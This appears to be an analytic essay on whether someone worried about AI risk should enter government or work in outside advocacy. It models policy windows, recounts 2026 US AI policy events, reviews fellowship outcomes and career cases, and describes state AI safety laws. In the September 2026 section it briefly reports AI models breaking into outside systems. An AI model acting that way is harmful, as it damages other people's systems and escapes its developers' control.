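Anthony Fauci had run the US government's infectious disease institute since 1984 and fits the description well. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, had worked mainly on HIV and was running the American global AIDS programme. Carter Mecher had helped write the government's plan for closing schools and limiting gatherings in a pandemic. In early 2020 he was a doctor at the Department of Veterans Affairs, sending increasingly urgent emails to other specialists. The country adopted measures like his in March, but he wasn't briefing the president. Scott Atlas, a radiologist who had criticised lockdowns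 on television, became a presidential adviser that August. The British government picked Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, to lead its search for vaccines.

Existing posts and contacts seem to have determined whom governments brought in, while much of what those people proposed came from long preparation. Even Bingham had invested in drug companies for decades. Mecher's case is encouraging for specialists without rank, since his plan was used without him in the White House, though it might have been used sooner if he had been there. These are a few famous people, and a count of everyone whom governments consulted might show a different pattern.

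### Counting the windows someone can catch

Suppose policy windows open at random, 0.3 times a year on average, and that policy work stops mattering at a deadline either 5 or 12 years from now. Someone who is ready after $r$ years can expect to catch

$$w = 0.3 \times (D - r)$$

windows before a deadline $D$ years away, or none if $r$ is larger than $D$.

| | Deadline in year 5 | Deadline in year 12 | Average at even odds |
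|---|---|---|---|
| Ready after one year | 1.2 | 3.3 | 2.25 |
| Ready after eight years | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

If the two deadlines are equally likely, the slower path must be 2.25 / 0.6 = 3.75 times as effective per window to be worth as much as the faster one. If the early deadline has an 80% chance, the slower path must be 6.75 times as effective. Even if the late deadline were certain, it would have to be 2.75 times as effective.

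Tess's senior influence, an invented figure, is five times an advocate's. That would exceed the required 3.75 times if she were ready after eight years, but she needs ten to become senior. She can then expect only 0.6 policy windows before the late deadline, so she must be 7.5 times as effective as an advocate to match one. If she also has a fifth of an advocate's effect from the end of her first year until she is senior, the requirement falls to about 6.2 times, which is still more than five.

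Doubling the guess of 0.3 windows a year would double the count for both paths, leaving the ratio between them unchanged. A generous count of American AI policy since the end of 2022 might include Biden's 2023 order and two episodes in 2026, or about 0.75 a year, while a count limited to federal laws that bind AI companies on safety would be zero. The rate does matter if successes after the first add nothing. The chance of catching at least one window is $1 - e^{-w}$, where $w$ is the expected number of windows. That chance averages 83% for the fast path and 35% for the slow one, so the slow path would need to be only about 2.4 times as effective to match the fast one.

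### From Mythos to the June order

Before April 2026, the Trump administration had mostly been removing AI rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists achievements that include scrapping Biden's policies and signing a December 2025 order against a patchwork of state laws.

That April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to a small group of trusted partners. The Associated Press' *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested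 licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026) reports that officials also feared AI-enabled cyberattacks before the midterm elections. By then, the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency had lost about a third of its staff.

Trump cancelled the signing of a first order on 21 May and signed a weaker one on 2 June. It asks companies to let the government examine powerful models up to 30 days before other partners receive them, down from 90 in the earlier draft. Sharing is voluntary, and under one clause the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits David Sacks with the shorter period and the voluntary terms. He and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for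 the licensing clause.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed, but both sides can be right because the administration's tone had shifted more than its rules. In NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access*, a spokesman for an AI safety advocacy group called the order "an immense shift" in tone from an administration that had dismissed safety concerns. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* argues that the order is unlikely to change what companies do, since most leading developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release.

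Less than two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further and imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company's Fable and Mythos models came down. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes this as, in effect, a licensing regime that could spread to other labs. The administration had disclaimed licensing in one document, then came close to it using a power it already had. That power belongs to the department Tess would be joining, so this is the year's best example of why a post there might matter. But Lutnick signed the letter, and nothing public shows what the Bureau's staff contributed.

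### September, and the elections in November

Officials spent the summer working out details. Senior members of the administration met almost daily to discuss possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). They finished the voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

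Attention to AI risk surged that month as reports of models breaking into outside systems accumulated. Anthropic had disclosed four such cases, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies agreed to internal controls on their most advanced models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by independent board members. The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". The same day, Trump ordered the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial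 intelligence".

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It has 120 days to work, which would end around the start of February 2027. Its co-chair, Scott Kupor, told Curi (2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*) that rules based on "a static set of knowledge" could have unintended consequences. He plans to consult the energy, manufacturing, security and finance industries first. Tess could help the advocacy group write a submission within the 120 days, whereas if she chose the Bureau, she would probably still be waiting for her clearance.

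The midterm elections on 3 November have had no clear effect on AI policy yet. The Democrats won, but the new members don't take office until January. When a chamber changes hands, the new majority picks the committee chairs and hires most of their staff, so the vote may help people looking for congressional jobs this winter.

### Who shaped the responses

The people whom reporters name were nearly all senior appointees or had the president's ear.

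| Person | Post | Part in the 2026 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent | Treasury Secretary | Warned the banks; took Amazon's safety concerns about Anthropic |
| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff until this autumn | Coordinated the agencies; reopened contact with Anthropic |
| Howard Lutnick | Commerce Secretary | Imposed the June export controls |
| David Sacks | Outside adviser, formerly White House AI adviser | Weakened the June order |
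| Ryan Baasch | Deputy director, National Economic Council | Pushed for the clause against licensing |
| Sean Cairncross | National Cyber Director | Held technical meetings; clashed with Bessent |
| Chris Fall | Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Held technical meetings with outsiders' access to models at stake |
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Has led the task force since October |

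Bessent's prominence shows how much position and initiative counted. He had no formal responsibility for testing AI, but he worried early about the banks. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that he thought a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly. TechCentral.ie places him and Wiles in a middle camp that wanted companies to give early access voluntarily, which is roughly what the order provides for. The order also gave the Treasury a new clearinghouse for software flaws. Lawfare finds it unclear why the Treasury should run it, and CSIS notes that the agencies with most of the government's cyber expertise got only consulting roles.

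News stories name senior officials and rarely the staff who write their memos, so this list is weak evidence that junior people did nothing, but better evidence that specialists didn't choose the direction. Some of the technical staff were also leaving. By June, Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, and Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, planned to go. Then Wiles left too. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the gap she left after running AI policy for eight months. Someone who had spent those months earning her office's trust would now have to start again with other people, so a newcomer would be less far behind.

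### Trust, haste and late windows

The 2026 episodes support the objection that windows favour proposals already drafted and people already trusted. The June order mostly extended an existing testing arrangement, and Sacks could change it from outside because Trump listened to him. Tess might learn a subject in one year but need three before anyone relied on her. In the model, a fast path that takes three years gives her 1.65 windows on average instead of 2.25, so the eight-year path needs to be only 2.75 times as effective to match it.

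Laws passed in haste can also be bad. The Senate passed the PATRIOT Act by 98 votes to 1, and the government later used one of its sections to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorise this, and Congress ended the programme that June, almost fourteen years after the Act passed. Leicht expects the same danger on a larger scale if AI causes mass unemployment or a military scare, because some of the most reckless policies have followed such disruptions. The model counts every window as a gain, but in some, a specialist would do the most good by talking officials out of a bad idea. She could also ask for an expiry date in the law. Congress put one on many of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers, though it later made most of them permanent.

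The last window may open too late to matter. Leicht warns that even a shock that moves legislators could come too late for states to build the capacity to respond, and that officials facing many alarms at once will struggle to pick out the important ones. Measures also take time to work. If each takes a year to have any effect, windows that open in the last year before the deadline are useless, and the eight-year path must be 4.3 times as effective as the one-year path, rather than 3.75 times. If each takes two years, it must be 5.5 times as effective. The delay varies widely by measure. Training a corps of inspectors could easily take two years, whereas Lutnick's export controls took Anthropic's models offline within about a week.

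## What became of people who entered AI policy from 2018 to 2024

Two American fellowship programmes, TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, have together placed more than 200 people in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Many arrived with technical skills and no experience of government, so their careers are a near test of the fast path, on which someone is ready for a policy window after about a year. The programmes' figures show where alumni went to work but not how many gained authority or changed a policy, which would be better evidence of whether these careers pay off.

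### What the programmes count

According to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers*, the programme had 130 fellows between its start in 2015 and the end of 2025, and 35 of them (27%) became full-time congressional staff, including five in 2025. Two of those five now handle export controls, one for Senator Cynthia Lummis and one for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. This is the strictest measure any programme uses, and outsiders could check it because a job on Capitol Hill is easy to define, but it doesn't show how long people stayed in those jobs.

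A looser measure from TechCongress (2025) gives a much higher figure, with two thirds of its alumni in "the public sector and social impact spaces", which could include a charity or a start-up with a social purpose. Many fellows also had little to do with AI. Aleena Khan (2026), in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, mentions journalists, geneticists and public health researchers among them.

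Horizon reports better results, but it uses a broader definition. According to its call for 2027 fellows, published in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time roles in policy and government. That figure presumably includes permanent think tank jobs, and the call gives no separate figure for government.

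A year earlier, the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* gave the same figure of more than 90% and a second figure of 100% that included people who had gone on to graduate school. Someone who spent six months at a think tank and then began a six-year PhD would count toward the 100%, even though Wildeford argues against such plans.

These percentages describe few people. Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, according to its early 2026 job advert, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. Some were still in their placements, so there were probably several dozen alumni, and the earliest had finished only about three years before.

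Founders Pledge, which advises donors, interviewed several current and former Horizon fellows when the programme had placed just over 50. All of them said it had affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to stay, though fellows whose salaries come from the programme have some reason to speak well of it. Founders Pledge recommended the programme in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* but judged it too early to assess its effect on careers with confidence.

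Horizon's fellowship began as an Open Philanthropy project, and its first class of 15 fellows started work in the summer of 2022. The class cost $2,869,940, according to Open Philanthropy, or about $191,000 per fellow. Ten fellows worked on AI: seven at think tanks, two in Congress, and only one, Lisa Einstein, at a federal agency. By September, Open Philanthropy was taking applications for a second class "due to the success of our first cohort". The first fellows had been at work for a few months at most, so "success" can only have meant recruiting and placing them.

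No similar count seems to exist for CSET, the Georgetown think tank where several of Biden's technology officials had worked. Its famous alumni are not representative, because the press rarely covers research fellows who leave for jobs such as consulting.

### Compared with people who almost got in

Even a perfect count of alumni wouldn't show what the fellowships achieved, because fellows are unusually able and already want to work in policy, and many might have found policy jobs anyway. At least twelve of Open Philanthropy's first 15 fellows had a graduate degree. One was a physicist who had worked at Nvidia, and another had already been a policy fellow at the National Science Foundation.

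The best evidence comes from outside AI. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) compared fellows with finalists who didn't get a fellowship, using job histories from the public professional profiles of 2,141 applicants to four American programmes. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The gap later narrowed but remained statistically significant for at least eight years after the programme began. Still, 57% of the finalists also worked in government at some point.

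If Horizon had an effect of that size, and 90% of its alumni work in policy, then 60% would have worked in policy without it, and the programme would be responsible for one in three of the alumni who do. At the 2022 cost, a donor would pay about $640,000 for each additional person working in policy. The true effect could be smaller, because Linos and colleagues measured only government jobs and a think tank may be easier to enter without help. It could also be larger, because an engineer with no contacts in Washington may need an introduction more than the average applicant to an ordinary public service programme does.

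The comparison is also imperfect because selectors presumably turned down the candidates who seemed weaker, and some of those might have fallen behind even with a fellowship. The method removes differences between the groups that were stable before they applied, but not those that would have appeared only later. One of the four programmes, the Presidential Management Fellows, recruited people with new graduate degrees into federal agencies and would have suited Tess well, but it closed after Trump ordered its abolition in February 2025.

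Fellows may also be less likely to stay in government if permanent jobs pay less than the fellowship. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that too high a salary would attract people unwilling to work for government pay afterwards. The base salary for most fellows was then $105,000. For the 2027 class it is $130,000, which is between the starting salaries for federal grades 13 and 14 in Washington. A fellow who could enter the civil service only at grade 9, as Tess would, would have to take a very large pay cut to stay.

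### Seven careers

The careers below all led to a post with some authority, which here means running a team or leading a government's work on part of AI policy. Each career is counted from the first job or fellowship on the way to that post, even if the person already had experience in another field.

| Person | Start | First post with authority | Years | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saif Khan | CSET, 2019 | Director at the National Security Council, 2021 | 2 | Commerce Department until January 2025, then a think tank |
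| Tarun Chhabra | CSET, about 2019 | Technology coordinator at the National Security Council, 2021 | About 2 | Left in January 2025; joined Anthropic |
| Ben Buchanan | CSET, about 2019 | Led White House AI policy from the Chief of Staff's office, 2023 | About 4 | Left in January 2025; Johns Hopkins University |
| Victoria Houed | Fellow in Nancy Pelosi's office, 2020 | Director of AI policy in a Commerce Department office | Under 5 | Left by mid-2025; works on access to government benefits |
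| Elizabeth Kelly | White House economic staff, 2021 | Director of the US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | 3 | Left in February 2025; joined Anthropic |
| Lisa Einstein | Fellow at a cybersecurity agency, 2022 | The agency's chief AI officer, 2024 | 2 | Resigned in February 2025 |
| Jade Leung (UK) | GovAI, 2018 | Chief technology officer of the UK AI Safety Institute, 2023 | 5 | Also the prime minister's AI adviser from 2025 |

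The typical wait was about three years, far less than the ten that Tess expects at the Bureau. The three-year figure is misleading for a new graduate because most of these people needed closer to ten years, counting from their first professional job. Khan had been a lawyer for a decade, Chhabra had first entered government in 2013, and Kelly had worked in the Obama White House. They spent the early years on other work that turned out to be useful.

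Einstein is a better model for Tess. She was in the class of 2020 of a master's programme in international policy, according to Stanford FSI's *Lisa Einstein to Lead Artificial Intelligence Efforts*, and also took a degree in computer science. She joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as a fellow in 2022. CISA made her its senior adviser for AI in 2023 and its first chief AI officer in August 2024. Because the chief AI officer post was new, nobody was already in line for it.

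Houed took a less direct route to Commerce. She had been a software engineer and product manager before her fellowship, and she worked at Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, before joining the department. Because she was working elsewhere, she could not have spent three or four years learning how Commerce promotes people.

All seven are on the list because they succeeded, so they show how fast people can rise but not how often this happens. The table would look the same if 20 other people had started alongside each of them and got nowhere.

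The six Americans also didn't hold their authority for long. By the middle of 2025, all of them had left the posts in the table, most because the presidency had changed hands. Kelly had run her institute for a year, and Einstein had been chief AI officer for six months. But Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, joined the British institute under a Conservative government and kept her post when Labour won the 2024 election.

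The earlier calculation may have used the wrong kind of career for Tess. It had her wait until 2037 and then keep an influence of 5 indefinitely, whereas these people gained authority early and soon lost it. Suppose instead that she starts in government in January 2027 with an influence of 0.2, reaches 5 at the start of 2030, holds it for four years and then drops to an advocate's influence of 1. If she hasn't been promoted by 2030, she leaves and becomes an advocate. On plain decision importance, this plan is better than starting in advocacy if her chance of promotion is above about 18%. On the DIAL weights, the chance has to be above about 43%, because they give more weight to the first three years, when she has little influence. Whether government still makes the decisions after 2036 doesn't affect the comparison, since by then she has the same influence under either plan.

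This test is much easier to pass than the one for the ten-year ladder. But none of the programmes reports the chance of a quick rise to authority, and their placement rates are a poor substitute. The 27% of TechCongress fellows who became congressional staff include junior aides as well as committee experts, so the share who reached an influence close to 5 must be lower.

Two of the seven now work for an AI company. Both would be losses in a count of government jobs, though a count of "policy" jobs might include Chhabra, who went to Anthropic to run its national security policy. Neither count would measure influence well, because someone at a leading lab may affect how it tests its models more than an official could, or may spend their time defending the company's interests in Washington.

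### The cuts of 2025

About two and a half years after she arrived, Einstein was in charge of her agency's AI work but was still a probationary employee. According to Nextgov's *CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month* (2025), the agency offered her deferred resignation, which let staff agree to leave later and keep their pay until then. She turned it down, then resigned in February 2025 during the administration's mass layoffs. One person familiar with the matter told Nextgov that she left voluntarily, so a count of dismissals would not include her, even though she made her decision amid the cuts.

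Probationary status like hers was common in AI work because so many of the staff were new. Biden's 2023 order had started a hiring drive that brought more than 200 AI specialists into federal agencies by the summer of 2024. Those with two-year probation periods were still on probation when Trump took office. The administration's cuts began with probationary employees, so people who had just followed the advice to enter government quickly were more exposed than colleagues with ten years' service.

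Kelly left the US AI Safety Institute at the start of February 2025. Within weeks, news organisations reported that its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was about to dismiss nearly 500 probationary staff. The agency dismissed far fewer, and the institute survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A newcomer there that March would have kept the job but spent weeks expecting to lose it. None of the expected-value models includes this drawback of junior government work.

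There seems to be no reliable count of the AI specialists who left government in 2025. Horizon's figure doesn't help, because it includes alumni who moved into a full-time role after their fellowship, whether or not they still have it. It was "over 90%" both before and after most of the departures. Einstein would still be counted, although she no longer holds the post that qualified her.

### A failed attempt

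The programmes' figures also leave out everyone who never got a place. Few of those people write about it, but one Canadian software developer did. The developer had a first-class philosophy degree from Oxford and about five years of programming experience. In 2023, worried about AI and convinced that researchers and officials were misunderstanding each other, the developer enrolled in a well-connected master's programme in international affairs, funded by scholarships.

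It went well at first. The developer wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for an AI crisis, found an outside expert to help assess it, and sent summaries of safety research every couple of weeks to a senior official at Canada's industry department. The developer then got a government internship, which gave access to internal job listings. After graduating, the developer applied for every government post that seemed related to technology policy, and to every organisation linked to the International AI Safety Report that had a vacancy. None offered an interview, and the developer gave up about a year after the internship ended.

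The developer's explanation is partly that Canada had few suitable jobs and a government likely to cut spending. The other reason they give, which applies anywhere, is that employers wanted people who had already worked in AI governance and didn't count a master's degree, a thesis and an internship as such work. Officials and researchers had repeatedly told the developer that they sounded well qualified, but this encouragement didn't lead to a job.

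American fellowships help people find a policy job, which the developer couldn't do. Horizon gives the people it selects introductions, feedback on applications and interview practice, and it says nearly all of them find a host. Being selected is the hard part, and Horizon's calls for applications don't include the odds. A student comparing a master's with an entry-level job should allow for a result like the developer's, with two years spent on the degree, another on the search and no policy job at the end. If one graduate in four never finds policy work, the average gain in Levin's example falls from 40% to 5%.

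### Who pays the fellows

Donors pay most of these salaries, which critics say buys them influence. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Besides those working for Schumer's three allies, Lazzaro lists fellows in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and on two congressional committees helping to develop AI rules. Another fellow, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, which made the funder's ties to the company look closer.

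Some critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies immediately. Others objected to the arrangement itself, whatever the fellows believed. The Washington Examiner quoted Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight as saying that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", where they might write the new laws on AI.

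In response, Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the fellowship independently even while Open Philanthropy was incubating it. He said Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want fellows to achieve a specific policy outcome. He added that former employees of AI companies can be among those companies' sharper critics. The Washington Examiner found some support for his account. Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and some fellows had published essays against heavy regulation or against the idea that AI could be catastrophic.

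These are good answers to the charge that donors tell fellows what to do, but weaker answers to the charge that donors decide which kinds of people and subjects get into government. When Open Philanthropy launched its *Technology Policy Fellowship*, it said it aimed to grow the community working where US policy meets its own "longtermism-motivated work". A funder with that aim can get most of what it wants by paying for people who know its subjects and then leaving them alone. That fellowship has since closed, and Horizon now raises money from several sources. But Good Ventures, a foundation run by the couple behind Open Philanthropy, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

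A donor would be putting someone who worries about AI risk into an office that might never have paid for such a person. Tess might find the arrangement attractive for that reason, which is also why critics dislike it. Reporters will probably ask who pays her. Stretton's complaint applies to any fellow who works on a subject her funder cares about, even if she has never spoken to anyone there.

Both sides assume that fellows change policy, and a list of placements can't show whether they do. When the Chronicle asked for highlights of the first year, Zwetsloot mentioned a fellow who had helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks. He described many of the other benefits he expected as "more nebulous and long-term", such as having enough people who could answer policymakers' questions about technology. He said this in November 2023, when there seemed to be more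 time for long-term benefits to arrive than there seems to be now.

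## Working inside government compared with advocacy and analysis outside it

The calculations so far have defined the influence of Tess's advocacy job as 1. In practice, advocates' achievements range from a new state law to a list of signatures, and advocacy differs from a government job in ways other than speed.

| | Inside government | Advocacy or analysis outside |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first influence | Months of hiring, sometimes more than a year with a clearance | Weeks to a first meeting, one to two years to a state law |
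| Access to decisions and secrets | Sees drafts early, and classified material with a clearance | Depends on invitations |
| Freedom to speak | Speaks for the government and can't publish drafts | Can publish, within limits set by employers and donors |
| Dependence on the party in power | High for appointees; civil servants stay but may be ignored | The work continues, but the people who listened may leave |
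| Control over the subject | Superiors and events decide | Mostly the person's or the group's own choice |
| Replaceability | Someone else would usually fill the post, perhaps without caring about AI risk | The work may not happen at all without that person |
| Risk of harm | Higher, because mistakes have official force and are slow to reverse | Lower, though a bad campaign can discredit a good idea |

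### Carrying a policy out

A law does little until officials carry it out, and it can fail at that stage. Congress passed major laws against the opioid epidemic in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022. 80,000 Hours explains that the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegal fentanyl drove the increase. An official running a programme can sometimes adjust it when the problem changes like this, whereas an advocate has to persuade someone in government to do it.

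AI policy has the same difficulty. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) finds that by late August 2026, agencies had completed seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. Nine more were in progress, and there was too little public information to judge the other 33. Agencies did best where they could comply by publishing something, and worse where they needed money, construction or other agencies' cooperation.

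California's AI safety law, SB 53, is at this stage now. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists choices the state still has to make, such as how detailed companies' safety plans must be and which incident reports to look at first. The law exempts the incident reports from public records requests, so the advocates who campaigned for it can't read them, but a fairly junior official in the state's emergency services office might be able to.

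### Advantages of staying outside

Outsiders can choose a subject that nobody in government has asked about and keep working on it after an election, but they are further from decisions. Andrew Selee, a former think-tank executive whom 80,000 Hours quotes, says that if the test is getting policy implemented, most think tanks "would probably fail most of the time".

A few outsiders have more power than the officials drafting a policy. David Sacks told the officials drafting Trump's AI order that he could accept it, days before Trump cancelled the signing in May 2026. Raw Story's *Trump's abrupt reversal on popular AI policy caught insiders off guard*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Sacks's change of mind helped to stop the order and surprised many of those officials. Tess would have far less access to the president than Sacks had.

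### State laws in California and New York

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers test the largest AI models for catastrophic risks. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, Newsom objected that a bill covering only the most advanced models could give people a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts for a better approach.

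Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The experts reported in June, and on 9 July *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from his office, announced amendments based on their advice that would require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. Those provisions became law less than 12 weeks after they were announced, but the whole effort had taken nearly 20 months.

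Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credits a "multi-year campaign" by Wiener and three advocacy groups, including itself. The group has an interest in claiming credit, but the order of events supports its claim. If Wiener and the groups hadn't got SB 1047 through the legislature, Newsom would probably not have convened the experts whose report shaped SB 53.

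The law is much weaker than the bill they started with. *SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists the cuts made to meet opponents' concerns. They lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030. Companies no longer had to publish their risk assessments of models used only internally, and could send the state confidential summaries instead. That concession looks worse after the summer of 2026, when unreleased models caused the damage. The bill also stopped protecting contractors who report dangers, and it protects only employees whose job involves managing such risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed these protections.

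Advocates have since regained a little of what they lost on audits. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes one new law that lets the state accredit AI auditors and another that requires auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires AI companies to hire an auditor. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to write recommendations on mandatory audits and emergency shutdown powers, both of which SB 1047 had included more than two years earlier.

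New York's RAISE Act took about nine months from introduction to signing. It was introduced in March 2025 and passed in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The June version would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law drops the ban and relies mainly on disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the laws in California and Illinois, which are also built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

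There is much less evidence of what advocates changed in New York. Ziosi says SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's legislature passed its bill three months before SB 53 became law, so SB 53 can't explain why the legislature acted, but Ziosi's claim is consistent with the bill's amended text. If Ziosi is right, the people who worked on SB 53 also influenced two other states, and their 20 months look better spent.

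### Attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state laws, and in May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI rules as part of a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. This was the fastest of these outside victories, coming about six weeks after the House vote, but AI safety groups can claim only a small share of the credit because child safety campaigners, musicians, Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties also opposed the ban. A second attempt to pass a ban, through the annual defence bill, failed that December.

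The administration then acted without Congress. Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, and in January the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge them in court. In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress for a national standard that would override some of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and SB 53 was still in force in November. But advocates who get a law passed in Sacramento now have to keep defending it in Washington, and a hostile official can cause them a lot of work.

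### A campaign in the British Parliament

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, knew no British legislators when it began contacting them in December 2024. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed its statement, which calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. About 93 sat at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. Roughly half of the previously uncommitted politicians who met with ControlAI later signed.

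lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, compares this with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest and most resource-efficient. The assessment comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, as they disclose. Its figures support the claim about speed better than the claim about efficiency. ControlAI had about three people on this work, so it gained about 31 signatures per staff-year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won 246 supporters in five and a half years with one or two parliamentary staff, or between 22 and 45 per staff-year. Zero Hour also had volunteers and a much more familiar cause, so ControlAI's result is still impressive.

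Signatures are only a step towards policy. The campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords, and in March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Sobel also introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to prevent superintelligence, though Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) reported that by July 2026 politicians in London increasingly thought AI should be recognized as one.

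Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law gives an idea of how long outside advocacy might take to win a law on superintelligence. The campaign began in May 2005 with well over 100 staff, and the Climate Change Act passed three and a half years later, in November 2008. A superintelligence law that took as long would pass in mid-2028.

ControlAI also has little access to the ministers who would have to introduce such a law. Official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and about one with ControlAI. Officials in the technology department help prepare its ministers for meetings like these, so a British Tess might reach a minister sooner as a civil servant than as a campaigner.

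Outside groups can lose their influence in an election too. The Conservative Environment Network once had more than 130 MPs as members, but it had 49 after the 2024 election, in which the Conservatives lost most of their seats. ControlAI recruits from several parties, which gives it some protection against this.

### Dean Ball's four months in the White House

Dean Ball tried both routes within two years. After a decade at think tanks, he started a newsletter about AI in January 2024 and became known as a critic of SB 1047. Just after the 2024 election he published proposals for the next administration, and people about to join it contacted him. He accepted an informal offer from Michael Kratsios, who would run the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The office had little money for its own staff and took months to find an administrative way to employ him. MeriTalk's *Dean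 Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI* dates his arrival to mid-April 2025 and the announcement of his departure to 11 August.

His main task was the AI Action Plan. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Ball says the draft was about 75% similar to the final text by late April. He then spent two and a half months getting agencies to agree to it. He showed most of them only the parts they would have to carry out, so that they couldn't rewrite the rest. Because he held the draft, he could settle conflicts between their comments. The president unveiled the plan on 23 July.

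Ball found that the job left almost no time to think. He writes in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that a staffer might have 20 or 30 minutes for each request on the first day, but five at most by the end of the first month. He had done most of the research for the plan before he joined, and he advises others to arrive with their ideas "fully baked". Outside analysts therefore have an important role, because they have time to work out the ideas.

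He also missed being able to publish a tentative idea and learn from public criticism what was wrong with it. Anything he wrote while in government would have looked like government policy. More surprisingly, he felt that he had understood the AI companies better before he joined. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he explains that researchers who used to talk to him freely now wanted their employers' policy staff present, and those staff brought scripts. Access to secret information is one of the usual reasons for joining government, but it doesn't help much when the secrets are held by companies.

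Ball's stated reasons for leaving included that he was about to become a father and that he thought other people would be better at getting agencies to carry out the plan. He denied that anyone had pushed him out. The Wilson Center's figures suggest he was right that implementation was the hard part.

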